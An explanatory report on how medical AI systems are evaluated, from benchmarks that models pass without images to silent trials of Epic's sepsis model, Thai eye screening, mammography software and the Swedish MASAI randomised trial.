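The small losses on JAMA mean that a high JAMA score is poor evidence that a model can read medical images. They don't prove that the models did anything wrong, since a case description often contains enough history for a doctor to make the diagnosis too.

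In the last column, four models got 34% to 38% right without an image that the question required, while random guessing would give 20%. GPT-4o mostly refused to answer, which is sensible when the image is missing, but the benchmark counts refusals as failures. The prompt's instruction to reply only with an option also discouraged the other models from pointing out that the image was missing.

To find out why GPT-5 did better than guessing without the images, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with options from unrelated questions. When all four were replaced, its accuracy without images fell from 38% to 20%, the level expected from guessing, so its advantage had depended on the original options. The model may have been trained on these published questions, or the original wrong options may contain clues to the right answer. With images, the same change raised GPT-5's accuracy from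 66% to 91%, because unrelated options are easy to rule out.

The evidence from shuffling the answer options is weaker. After shuffling, GPT-5 answered fewer of the 175 questions correctly without images (56, down from 66) but more with images (124, up from 116). Gu and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the model relied on the position of the answers, but suggest that the gain may be random. The two changes are about the same size, and chance could explain both.

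In their last alteration, Gu and colleagues took 40 NEJM questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, and three other models lost between 24 and 34 percentage points. They acknowledge that the new images may be harder to read. GPT-5 still chose the answer that matched the new image about half the time, so it was not ignoring images altogether.

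Newer models have replaced all of these, and Gu and colleagues found that accuracy in stress tests improved from one generation to the next. The results are still useful as evidence about benchmarks. GPT-5 scored above 80% on both journals' questions, but its score depended much more on the images in one set than in the other. Ranking models by score would not show that difference.

### Similar tests on later models

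*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. In a separate test without images, models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time. GPT-5.1 did worse when told that there was no image and asked to guess than when left to assume that there was one.

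Asadi and colleagues also trained a small language model that can't process images. They used the public training questions of ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On the benchmark's held-out questions, this model beat every leading model they compared it with and scored more than 10% above the radiologists' average. The researchers had kept the test questions separate, as a hold-out test requires, but patterns in the questions' wording served as a shortcut in both sets.

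*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems with publicly available weights by swapping images, because removing an image changes the task. The study asked the systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about X-rays from the Boston archive, such as whether a finding was present, and then replaced the X-ray with another patient's. If the new patient differs on that finding, a system that reads the image correctly should change its answer.

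Four systems responded to the images, but they changed only 48% to 60% of their correct answers when the finding differed. They also changed 18% to 26% of them when the finding was the same and the answer should not have changed. Another system, LLaVA-Med, answered yes to every question, which would score 100% on a subset of questions in which every finding was present. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

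The leading models of late 2026 are newer than any in these studies and may make better use of images. Their benchmark scores alone can't show whether they do, because a model can score well without using the images.

### Models alone and people using them

Even a valid score measures only the model's own answers. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what happens when people use the models. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student suddenly getting a very severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

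The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as an internet search. Each group supplied 600 responses.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
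| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using a model. It had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition, which implies that somewhat under half of its responses named one.

Bean and colleagues examined the conversations to find where the loss occurred. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of them, well below the 95% they reached when tested alone. One reason is that people left out necessary information. This happened in the first message of 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. When two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

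The second loss came at the end of the conversation, when participants gave their own answers and the share with a relevant condition roughly halved. The models had suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 39% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

Two common substitutes for testing with people, exam questions and simulated patients, would not have predicted how real users performed. The researchers scored the models on 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their scores on a scenario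 were unrelated to those of real people.

Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, using models that are now old and volunteers who acted out a script rather than describing their own symptoms. A newer model that asks better questions and makes fewer wrong suggestions might close much of the gap they measured, so their estimate of its size is dated. The study is stronger evidence that researchers can't estimate the gap from a model's exam score than it is of the gap's current size.

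Newer products can also fail in tests that involve no users. OpenAI launched its consumer tool ChatGPT Health in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that the tool underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies in a test of 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. The 960 responses come from only 60 cases, so the figure is less precise than the number of responses suggests. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reported that a later model was better at recognising when someone needs urgent care. It also reported that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week.

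Doctors can also misuse a model's advice, whether it is correct or incorrect. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 46 doctors each answered 16 questions about skin conditions with a model's help, without knowing that some of its answers or citations were wrong. The doctors' accuracy improved, but they also relied on the model when they should not have.

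### Real records and working clinics

Tests on real medical text are closer to practice than exam questions. BRIDGE, a benchmark from the American hospital group Mass General Brigham, uses health records, case reports and conversations between patients and doctors. According to Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026), top models score about 92 on medical exams but only 44.8% on BRIDGE's tasks. This large gap is hard to interpret because the tasks and the scoring differ as well as the text.

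The most informative evaluation tested a language-model tool in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of the tool, describes how it works. When a clinician enters a diagnosis or treatment in the electronic record, the model checks it and displays a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no action is needed, yellow provides advice, and red prompts the clinician to review the decision.

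Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a trial, described in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to use the record with the model (52) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was expert-judged treatment failure within 14 days, which occurred in 2.2% of visits with the tool and 2.0% without it, according to the medical education site ReachMD. The difference was not statistically significant. Clinicians with the tool wrote better records and treatment plans, and an independent review found no sign that the tool caused harm.

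On Fryback and Thornbury's hierarchy, the trial supports a claim at level 4, better management, but not at level 5, better outcomes for patients. It doesn't prove that the tool has no effect on outcomes. If the two groups were equal in size, the percentages correspond to about 107 and 97 treatment failures. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.4 percentage points fewer failures with the tool to 0.8 points more, and it would be wider if it allowed for similarities between patients of the same clinician. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.8% with the usual 80% probability would take about 73,000 patients per group. The clinical reference service Epocrates also reports that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest gains in such a setting.

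*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* describes a pilot in a hospital emergency department in which staff integrated a language-model tool safely but used it less and less over four weeks.

### Whether general models travel better

Supporters of general-purpose models reasonably reply to the cross-hospital experiments that a model trained on a vast range of sources should depend less on any one hospital's machines, patients and labels. This is plausible for scanners and patient mix, but broad training doesn't help when two hospitals define a disease differently. It also doesn't help with differences in prevalence, which change the share of flags that are correct however the model was trained.

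There is little direct evidence. Lotfinia and colleagues repeated their image swaps on 1,380 questions from the Stanford archive, and every system behaved broadly as it had on the Boston questions. That supports the reply a little, but the test was about whether the systems used the image, and the consistent behaviour included not using it. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 beat two specialised clinical tools on medical benchmarks. Those tools are also built on language models, and the study didn't compare results between hospitals, so it doesn't test the reply.

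In the tuberculosis audit, thresholds for the ready-made models that match X-rays with text mostly failed to transfer. Asadi and colleagues found that naming a benchmark in the prompt raised models' scores, which suggests that the models had learned patterns specific to public datasets. A model can therefore score better on a well-known public dataset than it would elsewhere, even if its developers never set out to train it on one hospital's data.

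Differences in local practice also affect general models, and an account of shift based on scanners leaves them out. In one conversation from Bean and colleagues' study, the model recommended calling a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number, although the participants lived in the UK. The developers of the Kenyan tool adapted it to local diseases and national guidelines before using it. One of the trial's investigators, quoted in University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, says that researchers still need to test whether the findings apply to richer countries, where care is already of a high standard.

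A proper test would run the same model on recent records from many hospitals and report the results for each hospital separately. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) used real outpatient cases from several hospitals, but the sample was small and the models received fixed case descriptions instead of dealing with patients whose condition could change. The paper also notes that a model's answers depend on its version and the operator's instructions. If a vendor updates the model after the test, the hospital is using a version that nobody has tested there.

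## Observation of systems in routine use

Once a hospital uses an AI system every day, researchers can compare the system's output with what happened to the hospital's own patients. This comparison includes the blurred images, unusual cases and staff routines that a curated test set leaves out. Researchers have done this for a sepsis alarm in American hospitals, an eye-screening system in Thai clinics and software that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. Another team ran a breast-screening system on three years of images from routine patients in a British screening programme, where the system wasn't yet in live use.

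### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, and early treatment improves survival. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Hospitals can set it to alert staff when the score reaches a chosen threshold. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic had developed and validated the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The company reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

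Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside test of the model in 2021. They compared its scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis, excluding scores recorded after sepsis began. The AUC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%). Only 843 of these (12%) involved sepsis, and the model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%).

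The researchers also checked whether the alerts would have given doctors new information by looking at which patients with sepsis received antibiotics in time, meaning before onset or within three hours after it. The figures in Healthcare Innovation's article are enough to reconstruct the overlap between patients flagged by the alerts and patients treated in time, although the numbers for missed patients are approximate.

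| Patients with sepsis | Antibiotics in time | No antibiotics in time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 660 | 183 | 843 |
| Missed by the model | about 1,025 | about 685 | 1,709 |

The model flagged about 39% of the patients whom doctors treated in time, but only 21% of those whom they did not, so alerts were less common among the patients who most needed them. The model could have helped the 183 patients it flagged whom doctors had not treated in time. It flagged 6,971 hospital stays in total, or about 38 for each of these patients.

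### Why the developer's figure was higher

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from what counted as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to predict which patients doctors will treat for sepsis, and when. It can't learn to find the patients whom doctors overlook, because those patients count as healthy in its training data. Singh adds that the two teams defined sepsis differently and that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong.

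The model's inputs cause a related problem. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders a blood culture, then orders antibiotics at 11:00, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 14:00. If the model's score rises at noon because the record contains the antibiotic order, an evaluation based on the formal criteria counts this as a warning two hours in advance, even though the doctor has already started treatment. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the diagnosis has entered the data used to predict it.

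In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) calculated the performance of Epic's sepsis model three times, each time with a different cut-off for which predictions counted, to measure how much the cut-off matters. They used the scores the model had produced during 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020.

| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
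|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis). In 85% of stays with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. In the last row, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, the same as among all patients, so a flag at that stage did not help identify patients with sepsis.

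The AUC fell partly because the record contains fewer test results early in a stay, so any model has less data to work with before treatment begins. The AUC of 0.47 therefore doesn't prove that the model relied only on doctors' orders. But it does show that the model could not have helped Michigan's doctors recognise sepsis earlier, which matters more to a hospital than why the AUC fell.

The University of Michigan's own publicity article, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), misreports the AUC of 0.87 as the model correctly identifying a high-risk patient 87% of the time. An AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients. At the hospital's threshold, the model identified 79% of patients with sepsis, and only when the researchers included predictions made after treatment had begun.

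### Epic's reply and the model's second version

Epic disputed the 2021 study. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports the company's objection that the researchers chose a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, the company also complained that the researchers had used a different definition of sepsis.

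The objection about the threshold is weak. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts, but the model would have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed. The AUC covers every threshold, so the choice of threshold cannot explain the value of 0.63. The objection about the definition is much stronger. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83 for the same model, which matches Epic's best figure.

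Epic could also have objected that Michigan is only one health system. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. A large academic hospital such as Michigan's treats many such patients, so the model probably did worse there than it would at a typical hospital.

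The company has since replaced the model, but the study can't have prompted the work, which began four months before the study appeared. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* dates the start of development to February 2021. Version 2 reached customers in 2022. It uses Sepsis-3, an international definition that combines suspected infection with organ damage, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Hospitals have been slow to switch. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2 in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

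Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, each of which had retrained it on local records. At each site, they chose a threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
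|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. Version 1's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so the 0.63 in the 2021 study was just below that range. Version 2's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. This is good evidence that version 2 depends much less on what doctors already suspect.

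Performance still varies a lot between sites. From these four AUCs, the earlier prediction interval formula, with k − 2 degrees of freedom, gives a range from 0.65 to beyond 1 for a fifth health system. The thresholds vary even more. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer of them.

The last row of the table also affects the sensitivity. Version 2 can't make reliable predictions during a patient's first hour in hospital without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases. The model flagged 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of all patients with sepsis.

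Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 as a silent trial, scoring live patients without showing staff the results. They retrained it on local records and tested it on 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States. The same scores gave an AUC of 0.94 under Medicare's quality-reporting definition of sepsis, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition. A hospital that compares two products by AUC therefore has to check that both figures use the same definition.

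The mix of patients matters even more in these data. About 68% of the encounters were emergency department visits by people who then went home, almost none of whom had sepsis. Such patients are easy to rank below the very ill, which raises the AUC. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was only 0.75.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) show in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that the unit of analysis can also change the result. They studied 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston that ran version 2 of the model silently, without local retraining. The usual method takes one score per patient, which is the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest during the stay for everyone else. This method gave an AUC of 0.86, with about six false alerts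 for every true one.

Staff, however, receive alerts hour by hour rather than one score per patient, and must decide each time whether sepsis is on its way. Tuttle and colleagues tested whether a high score in any given hour was followed by sepsis within the next eight hours. The average AUC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. The results of the two methods differ partly because the usual per-patient method ignores earlier false alerts in patients who later develop sepsis. Most patients without sepsis also stayed only a few hours, which left little time for false alerts.

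The hourly figures may understate the model's performance, since an alert nine hours before the onset of sepsis counts as false even though a doctor might find it useful. Hospitals often reduce the number of alerts by silencing them for some hours after each one. In Tuttle and colleagues' simulation, silencing them for eight hours lowered the hourly AUC to 0.53, probably because early false alerts suppressed later true ones. A hospital's alert settings can therefore make an unchanged model less useful.

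### Diabetic eye screening in Thailand

In Thailand, the performance figures were good, unlike in the sepsis case, but conditions in the clinics caused difficulties. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so the national programme photographs the eyes of people with diabetes. A nurse assesses the photographs first and sends them to an eye specialist, whose answer could take up to ten weeks. Google developed a system that can grade a photograph within minutes.

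In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) tested the system on 25,326 photographs from the Thai programme. It detected 97% of the cases that needed referral, compared with 74% for the programme's human graders. Its specificity was 96%, compared with 98% for the graders. This was strong evidence of accuracy for its intended patients, because the photographs came from the programme that would use the system. However, the researchers included only photographs of good enough quality to grade.

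Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, then watched the system in use and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics. Google staff led the research, so they are unlikely to have exaggerated the problems. In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) as too poor to grade. Pupils widen in the dark, which makes the retina easier to photograph, but few clinics had a room that staff could darken. Nurses thought some of the rejected images were readable and found the refusals frustrating.

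The system also needed an internet connection to send each image for analysis. Uploads were slow in some clinics, and one clinic that lost its connection for two hours screened about 100 patients that day instead of 200. Under the study's rules, a patient with an ungradable image had to see a specialist at a hospital, which could mean a long journey and a day without pay. Because of this, some nurses advised patients not to take part.

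As in the macular degeneration example, ungradable photographs lead to referrals that the accuracy figures leave out. If 10 of 100 people at a clinic need a specialist, a system with 97% sensitivity and 96% specificity refers about 13 of the 100. If it can't grade the photographs of 20 people and the clinic refers them all, the total rises to about 31.

The system could still help clinics. Beede and colleagues found that nurses varied in how well they could judge the photographs, and an immediate result is valuable if the alternative is a wait of weeks. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) presents such fieldwork as a way to learn how an algorithm could help or hinder care before it becomes a finished product.

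Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) later published a prospective study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*. It covered 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020, overlapping with the fieldwork. The system had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4% for sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% and 95.5% for retina specialists who read the same patients' images. The clinics referred 31.5% of the patients because of eye disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight.

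The system stayed accurate in Thai clinics despite poor lighting and internet connections. The fieldwork and the prospective study measured different things, so their findings are compatible. A system can read most photographs as well as a specialist and still send many people on unnecessary journeys. Neither study compared these clinics with similar ones that lacked the system, so they can't show whether it saved anyone's sight.

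Problems with inputs aren't limited to clinics with few resources. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) reports on three models that read X-ray videos of the heart's arteries at a specialist hospital in Montreal. Over about six weeks, 92 of 607 attempted analyses (15%) failed, all because the imaging study didn't contain the kind of images the models needed.

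### Mammography software and fixed thresholds

In the UK's breast screening programme, two readers usually examine each mammogram, and one proposed use of AI is to replace one of them. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) tested a commercial product for this purpose in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*. They used the records of 55,916 women who attended one regional programme between 2016 and 2019, and began with a threshold fixed in advance.

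At that threshold, the software would have recalled 48.3% of the women for further tests, while the programme had recalled 5.0%. After the researchers chose a new threshold to suit the local images, the software's rate fell to 13.0%. In a programme with two readers, a flag from the software would normally lead to a further review of the mammogram before anyone recalled the woman, so a high rate would mainly mean extra work for radiologists.

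The threshold also stopped working within the same hospital when the programme upgraded the software on its mammography machines. The AI's recall rate roughly tripled, although the AI and its threshold had not changed. The upgrade had raised the AI's scores, whereas in the earlier example a drop in scores had lowered the pneumonia model's sensitivity. De Vries and colleagues had to set a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software.

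With these thresholds, the AI flagged 277 of the 303 cancers that the programme had found at screening (91.4%). It also flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers (34.1%), which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds after a normal result. This suggests that the software might find some cancers earlier than human readers. But 34.1% is an upper limit on the benefit, because a flag helps only if the readers then agree that something is wrong, and they had originally judged these mammograms normal.

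A sudden rise in recalls is easy to notice because a programme can count flags every week without knowing who has cancer. An upgrade that lowered the scores would be more dangerous. Recalls would fall, which might look like an improvement, and the missed cancers would be discovered only months or years later. For this reason, de Vries and colleagues recommend continuing to check the software after it goes into use.

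### Detectors of brain haemorrhage

Software that detects bleeding inside the skull is one of the most established uses of AI in radiology. It scans each head CT as it arrives and can move a suspected haemorrhage to the top of the radiologist's list. AuntMinnieEurope's *Momentum builds for AI use in intracranial hemorrhage cases* describes a review of published studies on 11 products with a CE mark, in which sensitivity ranged from 87% to 98% and specificity from 84% to more than 99%. However, 11 of the 19 papers reviewed concerned a single product, and the reviewers found none on two others. Only two papers used European data.

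Two recent studies examined one vendor's products in routine care. Chavoshi and colleagues (2025) tested a product on 101,944 head CTs from 17 hospitals in one American health system, and Savage and colleagues (2024) compared radiologists' work with and without such software at another centre. Willemink summarises both in *Real‑world validation still matters for imaging AI*. He writes for Segmed, a company that supplies medical imaging data, so he has a commercial interest in his conclusion that developers need more varied data, but the studies' figures don't depend on that conclusion.

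Chavoshi and colleagues found a specificity of 97.6%, but sensitivity depended strongly on the type of bleed and where the patient was treated. The software did well on large, fresh haemorrhages and worse on older ones and those smaller than 10 millimetres. Among outpatients, its sensitivity was 72.2%, below the lowest overall figure in the review of 11 products. It therefore helped least with the bleeds that radiologists also find hardest to see. An overall sensitivity from an emergency department would hide this effect of disease spectrum.

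That study's reference standard was the diagnoses that a language model extracted from the radiologists' own reports, with some manual checks. A small bleed that both the radiologist and the software missed would therefore count as a correct negative. If radiologists saw the software's result before writing their reports, the reports might also agree with it too often. Both effects would make the software look better than it was, so its true sensitivity for subtle bleeds may be even lower than reported.

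Savage and colleagues' study of 9,954 scans is more informative about benefit because it has a comparison group. Radiologists were right on 99.5% of scans without the software and 99.2% with it (p = 0.04). If the two groups were about equal in size, radiologists made roughly 25 errors without the software and 40 with it. Reports on positive scans were ready after an average of 147 minutes without the software and 150 minutes with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Savage and colleagues conclude that their results don't support using the software to detect haemorrhages.

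That conclusion is reasonable for their centre, where radiologists missed almost nothing and so had little room to improve. It is less convincing as evidence of harm because the researchers didn't assign scans to the groups at random, and a few more difficult scans in one group could account for 15 extra errors. The software might also be more useful at a hospital where scans wait for hours overnight before anyone reads them.

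### Benefit and harm without a comparison group

Most observational studies lack even an imperfect comparison group like this one, so supporters of a system may compare outcomes over time instead. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, Epic responds to the 2024 Michigan study by citing evidence that its model reduced the odds of death from sepsis by 44%. The figure comes from a study of version 1 that compared patients treated before a hospital introduced the alerts with those treated afterwards. Dutta and colleagues consider the study highly prone to bias because it identified sepsis from billing codes, and the alerts may have led staff to record milder cases.

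Suppose a hospital records 1,000 cases of sepsis a year and 150 of these patients die. After it introduces the alerts, staff look harder for sepsis and record another 300 mild cases that they would previously have treated as ordinary infections, and 15 of these patients die. The death rate falls from 15% to 12.7%, and the odds of death fall by 18%, although the alerts have saved no lives. Changes in treatment or in the time of year could also lower the death rate. In a real hospital the alerts may still have saved lives, but a before-and-after study can't separate their effect from these other causes.

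Alerts can also distort measured accuracy. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 20 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment, and doctors respond quickly enough to prevent it in 10. Only 10 of the 100 then have sepsis on record, so half of the correct alerts look like false alarms, and the more the alerts help, the less accurate the model appears. Alerts can also make the model look more accurate than it is. Under Sepsis-3, a suspected infection means that a doctor has ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help create the case it predicted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their study of version 2. They found no change in the rate of sepsis after the hospitals introduced the model, which makes a large effect unlikely. A silent trial avoids both distortions, but it can't show benefit because no doctor acts on the scores.

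Feedback from users is also a poor substitute for a comparison group. At the hospital in Montreal, clinicians rated only 15% of the reports, and 78% of those ratings were positive. Depending on the quality of the unrated reports, the share of all reports that were satisfactory could be anywhere from about 12% to 97%. Kadoury and colleagues don't treat the ratings as a measure of accuracy because clinicians looked more often at cases that the software had flagged or that seemed inconsistent.

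Harm is as hard to measure as benefit. Tuttle and colleagues warn that 24 false alerts for every true one could lead staff to ignore the alerts, but their model ran silently, so they could not observe how staff would react. To find out whether frequent alerts delay treatment, researchers would need to know how quickly similar patients receive antibiotics on wards without alerts.

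## Prospective and randomised trials in care pathways

A randomised trial supplies the comparison group that most observational studies lack. Researchers randomly assign patients to care with the AI system or to usual care, so apart from chance differences the groups are alike in age, illness and everything else. A change in billing codes or a bad influenza season affects both groups alike.

A trial in a care pathway measures the effect of using a system rather than its accuracy. It compares what happens to patients when staff have the system's output with what happens when they don't. Staff may follow the output, overrule it or have no time to act on it. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) points out that a risk model affects patients only through the decisions people make with it.

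According to *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), a trial that finds better outcomes supports the tested combination of model, clinicians and workflow, but doesn't establish that the model would improve outcomes on its own. If doctors at hospital A catch the pneumonia model's false alarms by checking older X-rays, a clinic without older X-rays may not get the same benefit.

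### Breast screening in Sweden

In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial, led from Lund University, tested whether one radiologist supported by AI software could safely read the mammograms of most women. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with higher scores.

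According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. If standard screening takes two readings per woman, 44% fewer leaves about 1.1, so nearly nine in ten women in the AI group must have had only one reader. A radiologist reading alone may miss cancers that a colleague would have caught. Some of these would appear before the next screening as interval cancers, so the researchers made the interval cancer rate their main outcome. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the results after two years of follow-up.

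| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women (95% confidence interval) | 1.55 (1.23 to 1.92) | 1.76 (1.42 to 2.15) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The interval cancer rate with AI-supported screening was 0.88 times the rate with standard screening (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Because the upper limit of that interval was below 1.20, the limit set by the trial's 20% margin, the researchers could conclude that AI-supported screening was non-inferior.

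The trial passed narrowly. A rough calculation suggests that two or three more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper limit past 1.20. Even with 93 interval cancers in each group, the trial would have failed with an upper limit of about 1.33, because so few events leave a wide margin of error.

### How "no worse" became "12% fewer"

The Lund University announcement reports 12% fewer interval cancers, which correctly describes the counts (82 against 93). Other reports presented this difference as an effect of AI. The ASCO Post's headline, *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, is in the present tense, although the article gives the confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* also states that AI-supported mammography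 reduces later diagnoses by 12%.

The MASAI trial doesn't establish a reduction in interval cancers. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. If the two methods had the same interval cancer rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. To have an 80% probability of detecting a true fall from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women, a trial would need roughly 600,000 women in each group, about eleven times as many as MASAI had.

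Reports of fewer aggressive cancers have the same weakness. Gommers and colleagues call these comparisons descriptive. The largest difference was in the faster-growing subtypes, with 43 interval cancers in the AI group and 59 in the control group. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in nine.

The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers diagnosed, at screening or in the interval afterwards, that screening found. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, which fits the 29% increase that Lund University reports. The AI group therefore had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer in the interval afterwards.

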